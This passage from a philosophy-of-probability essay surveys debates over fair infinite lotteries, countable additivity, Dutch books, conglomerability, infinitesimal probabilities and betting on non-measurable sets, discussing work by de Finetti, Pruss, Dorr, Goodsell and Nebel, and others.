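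Easwaran also gives an argument that doesn't involve bets. It compares the fair lottery with one in which a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the number of tosses is the winning number. Ticket n wins the coin lottery with probability 1/2ⁿ. Every ticket is more likely to win the coin lottery than the fair one, so every ticket holder would prefer to switch to it, although each lottery has only one winner.

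De Finetti's defence was that coherence concerns only finitely many bets. A Dutch book argument assumes that bets which are acceptable one at a time are acceptable together. De Finetti knew that this isn't strictly true, since people dislike risk, but thought it close enough for a few small bets. Extending the assumption to infinitely many bets would mean assuming what the argument is supposed to prove. Liu (2020), in *Countable Additivity, Idealisation, and Conceptual Realism*, calls this restriction a double standard, because the same theory assumes that bettors can work out every logical consequence of what they believe.

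However, infinite sets of bets can also guarantee a loss for people whose credences are countably additive, which is a reason to be wary of such sets. Vann McGee proved this in 1999 for anyone who gives infinitely many possibilities a positive probability, as long as the stakes have no limit. A simple case uses the coin tossed until it lands heads.

| Bet | You lose | if heads first comes on toss | You win | if heads first comes on toss |
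|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | 1 | $3 | 2 |
| 2 | $4 | 2 | $12 | 3 |
| 3 | $13 | 3 | $39 | 4 |
| 4 | $40 | 4 | $120 | 5 |

The bets continue in the same way, with each loss $1 more than the previous gain. Every bet is favourable, because the gain is three times the loss and half as likely. But if you accept them all, you end up $1 down. For example, if the first heads comes on toss 3, you win $12 and lose $13.

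So a sure loss from infinitely many bets doesn't always reveal irrational credences. But the coin bets need stakes that grow without limit, while no ticket in the fair lottery pays more than $1. Easwaran excludes traps like McGee's by requiring the prices of all the bets to add up to a finite amount. Someone who thinks there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be has another reason to dismiss such traps, but neither reason applies to the 50-cent trap.

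Bartha instead proposes that a bettor can treat two tickets as equally likely without having a credence in either. In the test bet, you receive $1 if ticket 5 wins and pay $1 if ticket 8 wins; otherwise, no money changes hands. If you think this bet is fair, your relative betting odds for the two tickets are 1. For a single ticket, any positive credence is too high, and 0 is too low because a free ticket might win. Bartha therefore assigns no credence to single tickets, so countable additivity does not apply.

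This handles Dutch books made of bets at exactly fair prices, but Easwaran's version is harder to handle. A million tickets together are worth at most $1, and all are equally valuable, so no ticket can be worth more than a millionth of a dollar. Bartha's bettor should therefore be glad to sell ticket 1 for 25 cents and, by similar reasoning, every other ticket at the bookmaker's price. To avoid the loss, the bettor also needs de Finetti's restriction to finitely many bets.

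### A foregone conclusion

The mathematician Lester Dubins sent de Finetti an example that takes only two bets. Someone tosses a fair coin, draws a number from one of two lotteries, and shows you only the number. If the coin lands heads, the number comes from a biased lottery that gives n with probability 1/2ⁿ. If it lands tails, the number comes from the fair lottery.

Suppose the number drawn is 7. The probability of heads and a 7 is 1/2 × 1/128, or 1/256. The probability of tails and a 7 is 1/2 × 0, or 0. Given a 7, heads therefore has probability 1. The same is true of every other number, so you know before the draw that you will end up certain of heads, even though your credence in heads is now 1/2.

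This violates conglomerability, which requires an event's overall probability to lie within the range of its probabilities conditional on the cells of any partition. A partition divides the possibilities into non-overlapping cells, here one for each number. Heads has probability 1 conditional on every cell but 1/2 overall.

A bookmaker can exploit this. Before the draw, you would pay $0.49 for a slip that is worth $1 if the coin landed tails. After you see the number, you think the slip is worthless and sell it back for $0.01. You have lost $0.48, however the coin landed. De Finetti's restriction helps less here because you never make more than two bets, although the bookmaker's plan has to cover infinitely many possible numbers.

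De Finetti said that such surprises seem paradoxical only until we get used to them, and proposed a better way to bet. Choose a cutoff, say 10, and guess heads if the number is 10 or less and tails if it is greater. You will be wrong only if the coin lands heads and the biased lottery gives a number above 10, which has a probability of 1 in 2,048. Someone who becomes certain of heads every time is wrong half the time. This is good advice, but following it means not adopting the credences given by your own conditional probabilities. Adopting them is called conditionalisation, and it is how people learn from experience in Bayesian theories, which treat probabilities as credences. Howson considers giving it up "a strategy of despair".

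Howson would rather give up the fair lottery. He proposes a rule weaker than countable additivity: if each proposition in a countable list has probability 1, then so does the claim that all of them are true. In Dubins's example, each proposition of the form "if the number is n, the coin landed heads" has probability 1. Together they imply heads, so heads would need probability 1 from the start. The rule also excludes the fair lottery, where "ticket n loses" has probability 1 for every n but some ticket must win. De Finetti would reject the rule for that reason.

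Countable additivity guarantees conglomerability for countable partitions, but not for uncountable ones. A defender of finite additivity can therefore reply that everyone must accept some failures of conglomerability. Dubins's example is still a stronger objection than the 50-cent trap, because the bettor loses in two ordinary transactions. The fault is also visible without any bets, since the person expects to become certain of something but refuses to believe it yet.

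The American statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory derives credences from a person's preferences between actions, also required only finite additivity. Liu finds Savage's reasons inconclusive. One reason was that countable additivity rules out giving every whole number the same probability. But Savage granted that one could fairly call it "flagrantly ad hoc" to assume that the world divides into any number of equally probable parts, and built the theory without that assumption.

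Savage's other reason for not requiring countable additivity was that countably additive credences could not extend Lebesgue measure to every set of real numbers. Ulam's theorem proves this if the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis both hold, but it is false in Solovay's model, where Lebesgue measure already covers every set. Liu would not require a credence for every set, since we have no idea what it would mean to base a decision on a non-measurable event. Savage conceded that his theory could be rewritten this way.

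### Probabilities smaller than any fraction

Some philosophers want every ticket to have the same nonzero probability. They accept regularity, the requirement that every possible event be more probable than an impossible one. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018), in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, point out that zero probabilities cause problems even when no bookmaker is involved. A ticket with probability 0 is worth nothing, however large the prize. And if we learn that the winner is ticket 1, 2 or 3, ticket 1 should have probability 1/3, but the usual formula for conditional probability gives 0 divided by 0.

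*Fair Infinite Lotteries* (Wenmackers and Horsten, 2010) gives each ticket an infinitesimal probability, which is greater than 0 but smaller than every positive fraction. The probability of a set of tickets is based on the fraction of the first n tickets that belong to the set, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For ticket 3 alone, these fractions are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. De Finetti's approach takes the limit of this sequence, which is 0, while Wenmackers and Horsten treat the whole sequence as a new kind of number.

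Two sequences represent the same number if they agree at a large set of positions. A free ultrafilter determines which sets are large. For any set of positions, exactly one of the set and its complement is large. No finite set is large, and the overlap of two large sets is large. The sequence for any ticket n agrees with 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … from position n onwards, so all tickets have the same probability. Wenmackers and Horsten write this probability as 1/α, where α is an infinite number that represents the size of the lottery. They replace countable additivity with a rule for sums of α terms, under which the tickets' probabilities add up to exactly 1.

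The existence of a free ultrafilter depends on a form of the axiom of choice. Different ultrafilters can also assign different probabilities to the same set of tickets. For example, the even tickets have probability exactly 1/2 if the even positions form a large set, and 1/2 − 1/(2α) if the odd positions do. Wenmackers and Horsten see no convincing reason to prefer either value.

Infinitesimals don't prevent the sure losses. A bettor who values each ticket at 1/α dollars would still willingly sell ticket n for 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ dollars. Pruss has pointed out that in Dubins's example, seeing a 7 would still raise the probability of heads to within an infinitesimal of 1. *Repelling a Prussian charge with a solution to a paradox of Dubins* objects that Pruss's argument relies on conditionalisation, which was already in dispute.

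The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals cannot preserve regularity. Suppose a fair coin is tossed in an endless series. Let p be the probability that every toss lands heads, and q the probability that every toss from the second onwards lands heads. The first toss is independent of the others, so p = q/2. But the later tosses are also an endless series of fair tosses, so it seems that p = q. Then p = p/2, and p must be 0, because no positive infinitesimal equals half of itself.

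Howson (2019), in *A better way of framing Williamson's coin-tossing argument*, denies that the two events have the same structure, because only the event with probability q happens if the first toss lands tails and all the others land heads. In *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, Howson concludes that, with infinitesimals, moving an event one toss later can change its probability. That seems right, and the same thing happens in the infinitesimal lottery. Moving every ticket up one place turns the full set 1, 2, 3, … into 2, 3, 4, …, and the probability falls from 1 to 1 − 1/α. Williamson thinks that the probability of a series of tosses should not depend on when it starts, but anyone who uses infinitesimals to keep regularity has to accept that it does.

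### Ranking every set is enough to double the ball

Someone who distrusts the axiom of choice might hope to compare the likelihood of all events without it, and avoid the Banach–Tarski theorem as well. Pruss (2013) showed that this is impossible. Suppose we can rank all subsets of the interval from 0 to 1, with ties allowed, in such a way that:

- a set never ranks above a set that contains it;
- if A and B are non-empty and don't overlap, and A does not rank above B, then A ranks strictly below A and B combined.

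Any regular probability defined on all the subsets, whether or not its values include infinitesimals, provides such a ranking. Pruss proved, without using the axiom of choice, that if such a ranking exists, the Banach–Tarski theorem is true.

Pruss's proof uses Pawlikowski's work, but there is also a direct argument with the rotations a and b. The sphere has as many points as the interval, so the ranking carries over to sets of points on the sphere. Once the poles are removed, each remaining point x has four neighbours, ax, a⁻¹x, bx and b⁻¹x. Since no reduced word cancels out, the orbit of x forms a tree, and removing x splits it into four branches, one containing each neighbour. We say x points to a neighbour if that neighbour's branch outranks the rest of the orbit. It can point to at most one, because two branches that don't overlap can't each outrank everything outside them.

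At least two neighbours always point to x. If the branch beyond a neighbour y ranks below the rest of the orbit, then y points to x, because the rest of the orbit is the branch beyond x as seen from y. So it is enough to find two branches that each rank below the rest of the orbit. If x points to one neighbour, the other three branches rank below the rest. If x points to none, each branch either ranks below the rest or ties with it. At most two branches can tie, which leaves at least two that rank below. If three tied with the rest, they would also tie with one another, and two of them combined would outrank the third by the second condition. But those two are only part of the rest of the orbit, which ties with the third, so they can't outrank it.

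For each x, we take one neighbour that points to x and rotate it onto x. This covers the whole sphere except the poles. Doing the same with a second neighbour that points to each x covers it again. No point gets used twice, since none points in two directions. If more than two neighbours point to x, we choose between them using a fixed order of the four rotations, so we don't need the axiom of choice. There are finitely many pieces, because each point moves by one of four rotations. We handle any unused points with Banach's theorem about sets that match parts of each other, and put the poles and the centre of the ball back in as before.

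Standard set theory without the axiom of choice therefore cannot prove that such a ranking exists, because it cannot prove the Banach–Tarski theorem. Pruss concludes that orthodox Bayesian theory fails, because it needs the ranking to exist and the theorem to be false. Only people who want their probabilities to respect rotations need the theorem to be false. Someone who gives up rotational symmetry, as Hoek does for objective chances, can accept the theorem and still rank every event. But anyone who wants both regularity and symmetry for all events gains nothing by rejecting the axiom of choice, since the ranking implies the theorem even without that axiom.

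## How should someone bet on an event that has no probability?

*Betting on paradoxical sets* (Pruss, 2015) shows that a few bets on events with no probability can each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. Suppose a point is about to land at random on a sphere. In one such bet, you receive $3 if it lands in a certain set and pay $2 if it lands in a rotated copy of that set. This looks favourable even if the sets have no probability, because they differ only by a rotation.

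Pruss's idea requires only two deals with Robinson's partition, in which one rotation carries B onto B ∪ C ∪ D and another carries C onto A ∪ B ∪ C. In the first, you receive $3 if the point lands in B and pay $2 if it lands in B, C or D. In the second, you receive $3 if it lands in C and pay $2 if it lands in A, B or C.

| The point lands in | First deal | Second deal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
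| A | $0 | −$2 | −$2 |
| B | +$1 | −$2 | −$1 |
| C | −$2 | +$1 | −$1 |
| D | −$2 | $0 | −$2 |

You lose at least $1 wherever the point lands. This trap needs only two bets, whereas the 50-cent trap in the infinite lottery needed infinitely many. It assumes only that you should accept unequal stakes in your favour when the two sides of a bet are equivalent, and nothing about probabilities. You could accept one deal and refuse the other, but it's hard to see a reason to prefer either one.

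### A range instead of a number

In *Non-Measurability, Imprecise Credences, and Imprecise Chances*, Isaacs, Hájek and Hawthorne (2022) propose giving such events an imprecise probability, which is a range from the set's inner measure to its outer measure instead of a single number. A measurable set keeps its ordinary probability because its inner and outer measures are equal. Each of Robinson's four pieces gets the range from 0 to 1. Rotating a set doesn't change its range, so the proposal appears to respect symmetry.

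Thong reports two of their reasons. First, non-measurable sets differ in ways that matter to a bettor. A set with inner measure 0.25 and outer measure 0.75 is a better bet than one with inner measure 0 and outer measure 0.0001, and we lose this distinction if we say only that neither has a probability. Second, a person who wants to have a credence in such an event "should not be doomed to failure".

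A third reason is that gaps in probability can spread to everyday events. Suppose a lamp lights up exactly when a spinner stops in Vitali's set. If we can't assign a probability to the spinner stopping there, we can't assign one to the lamp lighting up either.

A bettor who uses ranges can also refuse Pruss's deals. In the first deal, you gain $1 if the point lands in B and lose $2 if it lands in C or D. Both events have a range of 0 to 1, so the deal could be worth anything from −$2 to $1, and a cautious bettor would decline it. But this bettor no longer treats B and its rotated copy as interchangeable in a bet, even though they have the same range.

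The same difficulty appears when we compare events without betting on them. If two events are equally likely, adding a third that overlaps neither should leave them equally likely. With a fair die, for example, "1 or 6" is as likely as "2 or 6" because 1 is as likely as 2. Goodsell and Nebel prove in a few lines that symmetry conflicts with this rule, which they call additivity:

- By symmetry, B is as likely as B ∪ C ∪ D. Adding A to both makes A ∪ B as likely as the whole sphere. Removing A ∪ B from both then makes C ∪ D as likely as an impossible event.
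- By symmetry, C is as likely as A ∪ B ∪ C. Adding D to both makes C ∪ D as likely as the whole sphere.

So landing somewhere on the sphere would be as likely as an impossible event. Isaacs and colleagues avoid this result by giving up additivity. In their proposal, B and B ∪ C ∪ D both have the range from 0 to 1, but when A is added to each, A ∪ B keeps that range while A ∪ B ∪ C ∪ D has probability exactly 1.

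Thong had proved a similar result for a point in a cube, and concluded that Isaacs and colleagues must give up either additivity or transitivity, the rule that if X is at most as likely as Y, and Y is at most as likely as Z, then X is at most as likely as Z. Goodsell and Nebel reply that giving up transitivity wouldn't help. They count two events as equally likely if both are more likely than exactly the same events and less likely than exactly the same events. If X and Y are equally likely in this sense, and so are Y and Z, then so are X and Z, even if "more likely than" is not transitive.

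If we give up additivity, the case for ranges also weakens. We could instead use the midpoint between inner and outer measure as a precise probability, which would give each of Robinson's pieces 1/2. Rotations would not change these midpoints. They would not be additive, but the ranges aren't either.

### Thirty spins

Another objection concerns learning from experience. In *Does non-measurability favour imprecision?* (2024), Dorr imagines that God has two spinners, each with a lamp that lights up when the pointer stops at a "blessed" point. On the boring spinner, the blessed points form one third of the circle. On the interesting spinner, they form a set with inner measure 0 and outer measure 1. God tosses a fair coin to decide which spinner to give you. You spin it 30 times, and the lamp lights up 10 times.

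Dorr thinks you should obviously become more confident that you have the boring spinner. But suppose your credences match the ranges. The boring spinner produces your exact sequence of results with probability (1/3)¹⁰ × (2/3)²⁰, or 2²⁰/3³⁰. For the interesting spinner, the probability of any sequence ranges from 0 to 1. At one extreme, it could not have produced your results, so you must have the boring spinner. At the other extreme, it was certain to produce them, and your credence in the boring spinner should be

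2²⁰ / (2²⁰ + 3³⁰) ≈ 0.000000005.

Your lower credence therefore falls from 1/2 to about 5 in a billion, while your upper credence rises to 1. Any other results would also have reduced your lower credence, because even the most likely sequence on the boring spinner has a probability below 1. If you can't become more confident while your lower credence falls, then no results could make you more confident that you have the boring spinner.

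The fall is much smaller if we assume, perhaps more reasonably, that the interesting spinner has the same unknown chance of lighting the lamp on every spin, but the problem remains. After 10 lights in 29 spins, a chance of 10/29 fits the results slightly better than 1/3, so the lower credence is slightly below 1/2. The lower credence can never rise above 1/2, because some fixed chance always fits at least as well as 1/3.

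Some philosophers favour another learning rule, under which we first discard the probability functions that made the evidence very unlikely. Dorr points out that this makes matters worse. On the remaining functions, the interesting spinner was likely to produce exactly what you saw, so the upper credence in the boring spinner eventually falls too.

Dorr's larger worry is about science. Suppose physicists give some credence to the hypothesis that the chance of a neutron decaying in any given period ranges from 0 to 1. As they observe more neutrons, their lower credence in every rival hypothesis will approach 0, whatever they observe. A defender of ranges could say that we should act as if we had become more confident. But physicists want to know how neutrons decay, and acting as if they knew doesn't give them that knowledge.

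### Giving up symmetry

Goodsell and Nebel keep additivity and reject symmetry. Part of their case compares two tickets for the same prize. The first wins if the point lands in B, and the second wins if it lands in B, C or D. By symmetry, the second ticket is no better than the first, even though it also wins in C and D. If any real chance of an extra win makes a ticket better, then C ∪ D must be as likely as an impossible event. Comparing a ticket for C with one for A ∪ B ∪ C gives the same result for A ∪ B. But the point has to land in either A ∪ B or C ∪ D, so they can't both be as likely as an impossible event.

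Pruss's *Strict Dominance and Symmetry* (2023) describes two equivalent wagers, one of which always pays more. This example is harder to dismiss than a ticket with an extra chance of winning, since someone could reply that an extra chance doesn't always make a ticket better. The construction uses an angle that is an irrational number of degrees. Two points of a circle are in the same class if repeated turns by that angle, forwards or backwards, carry one to the other. The axiom of choice lets us pick one starting point from each class. Every point of the circle is then some whole number of turns, n, from the starting point of its class, with n negative for backward turns.

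The first wager pays n/(1 + |n|) dollars when the pointer stops at a point with number n. For example, it pays $0.50 if n is 1 and about $0.67 if n is 2, and costs you $0.50 if n is −1. The payments increase with n but stay between −$1 and $1. The second wager is the same, except that after the pointer stops, we turn it by the chosen angle before working out the payment. This raises n by 1, so the second wager always pays more than the first. Yet the two wagers differ only in where we mark zero on the dial, which shouldn't matter on a fair spinner.

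Pruss says we could resolve the conflict by giving up the principle that a wager which always pays more is better, by weakening symmetry, or by restricting decision theory to wagers that someone could actually carry out. The third option would be enough if only measurable wagers can be carried out, because the conflict never arises for them. Rotating a measurable wager doesn't change its average payment, so the rotated wager can't always pay more than the original, since that would raise the average. Pruss also points out that anyone who accepts Williamson's argument about endless coin tosses already relies on this kind of symmetry.

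Goodsell and Nebel adapt the example to the sphere and take it as further evidence against symmetry. If you give up symmetry, you can assign an ordinary, finitely additive probability to every set. Whatever those probabilities are, the two deals at the start of this section have a combined expected loss of at least $1, so at least one of them is a bad bet and you can turn it down.

Giving up symmetry has a large drawback, because rotating a set can then make it more probable by at least 50 percentage points. The first rotation turns B into B ∪ C ∪ D, which raises its probability by the probability of C ∪ D. The second turns C into A ∪ B ∪ C, which raises its probability by the probability of A ∪ B. These two increases add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

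Dorr tries to make this easier to accept. Symmetry is most convincing when the two propositions are equally simple, as with "more heads than tails" and "more tails than heads". But "the pointer will stop at a blessed point" is simpler than "the pointer will stop exactly 17 9/44 degrees clockwise from a blessed point", and we often give simpler hypotheses more credence. This may justify some difference in credence, but it is hard to see how it could justify one as large as 1/2.

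### A weaker kind of symmetry

Goodsell and Nebel also consider a weaker principle, which they call invariance: if one set is more likely than another, it remains so when we rotate both in the same way. Invariance doesn't imply that a set is as likely as its own rotation, and it is compatible with additivity. For instance, we could count one set as more likely than another only when it contains the other and something more, and rotating both sets wouldn't change that.

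Invariance supports imprecise probability better than symmetry does, because it implies that some sets can't be compared. Suppose B is at least as likely as C. (If C is at least as likely as B, the same argument works after swapping B with C and A with D.)

1. The rotation that carries C onto A ∪ B ∪ C moves B inside D, since B and C don't overlap. So D is at least as likely as A ∪ B ∪ C, and therefore at least as likely as B.
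2. The rotation that carries B onto B ∪ C ∪ D moves D inside A. So A is at least as likely as B ∪ C ∪ D.
3. Now A is at least as likely as D, which is part of B ∪ C ∪ D, and D is at least as likely as A. Both must therefore be exactly as likely as the larger sets in steps 1 and 2. By additivity, B and C are then as likely as impossible events.
4. By invariance, so are B ∪ C ∪ D and A ∪ B ∪ C, which together cover the sphere.

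Since that is absurd, neither B nor C is more likely than the other, and they aren't equally likely either. Defenders of imprecise probability believe that some events can't be compared in this way, and here the failure doesn't come from inconsistent assumptions.

Imprecise probabilities usually take the form of a set of probability functions. One event is at least as likely as another if every function in the set gives it at least as high a probability. Thong shows that these comparisons are transitive and additive. They also satisfy invariance if the set includes every rotation of each of its functions. Isaacs and colleagues, however, insist that their ranges are "nothing like sets of precise probabilities".

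Requiring only invariance leaves out the intuition behind the debate, that a set and its rotation are equally likely on a fair device. Pruss makes the same objection about wagers, since we expect our preference between two wagers to stay the same when only one of them is rotated.

Goodsell and Nebel prove that invariance also conflicts with three ordinary judgments about what is likely. If we divide the sphere into a thousand equal segments and paint all but one of them red, the point is surely likely to land on red. It also seems that a likely event is more likely than one that isn't likely, and that an event and its complement are never both likely.

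They first show that B is not likely. If it were, it would be more likely than its complement. Rotating both so that C becomes A ∪ B ∪ C moves B into D and moves its complement to a set that contains B. A part of D would then be more likely than B. Since B's complement contains D, it would also be more likely than B, which is a contradiction.

Red is therefore more likely than B. Rotating both regions preserves this comparison and can turn B into B ∪ C ∪ D. The rotated red region is as likely as the original, so red is also more likely than B ∪ C ∪ D. It is then more likely than C and, by another rotation, more likely than A ∪ B ∪ C. Taking complements, D is more likely than the white segment. So B ∪ C ∪ D, which contains D, is also more likely than the white segment, and rotating back shows that B is too. But B has infinitely many rotated copies that don't overlap. A thousand of them together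 would be more likely than a thousand segments the size of the white one, which make up the whole sphere.

The proof assumes only that B is either likely or not. A supporter of invariance could stop using "likely" for non-measurable sets, but would then have to say that the question of whether B is likely has no answer.

### Declining to bet

All these proposals assume that we should have some opinion about non-measurable events. *Are nonmeasurable sets significant for epistemology?* (Li 2025) argues that we can reasonably have none. We can't test a hypothesis about such an event because real instruments report intervals, and any finite combination of intervals is measurable. For the same reason, nobody could read the result of the lottery machine built from Vitali's set.

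Li also argues that non-measurable sets are a by-product of the mathematics we choose. Statisticians could work in Solovay's model, where every set of real numbers is measurable, without losing anything they need. Li isn't claiming that non-measurable events are impossible, because having no credence in an event is different from having credence 0. Similarly, a machine-learning program searches only a limited class of functions, but that doesn't mean all other functions are wrong.

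The lamp is the hardest case for this view. Anyone can see whether it lights up, but if it depends on a non-measurable set, Li's gap spreads to something we can observe. Isaacs and colleagues argue that even a small credence in such a connection spreads the gap. Li answers that we shouldn't give the connection any credence. That is reasonable when someone only imagines the connection, but in Dorr's story God tells you that it may be real. Li replies that your 30 results have no probability on the interesting spinner, so you can't compare it with the boring one. You would then start with a credence of 1/2 in the boring spinner, see results that seem to favour it, and end up with no credence in it.

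Pruss would say that such a lamp is impossible. Pruss defends causal finitism, the view that no event can causally depend on infinitely many things. In another post, Pruss (2015) describes a trap with infinitely many coin tosses, where two sets of bets that seem worth $1.00 each pay at most $1.25 together. The only known way to use the axiom of choice to run such bets involves infinitely many causes. If causal finitism is true, nobody could pay out on Robinson's pieces, and Pruss accepts that not even God could arrange it.

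Rubio (2021), reviewing Pruss's book *Infinity, Causation, and Paradox*, describes the argument for causal finitism as a cumulative case, since the thesis eliminates many paradoxes at once. In one of them, people have been tossing a coin every day for an infinitely long time. Two complete histories of tosses belong to the same class if they differ in only finitely many places, and the axiom of choice lets you choose one history from each class. On any day, you can tell from the infinitely many past results which class the true history belongs to, so you can guess the next toss from that class's chosen history. You will make only finitely many wrong guesses, even though the tosses are independent and fair.

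But causal finitism also rules out harmless cases. It allows an infinite series of coin tosses but not a light that comes on afterwards if the long-run proportion of heads was exactly half. That event is measurable, has probability 1, and doesn't seem paradoxical. Banning the bets also doesn't settle how likely the events are. Even if nothing can depend on whether the point lands in B, it still lands either in B or outside it. And Goodsell and Nebel's proof that symmetry conflicts with additivity doesn't involve any payments.
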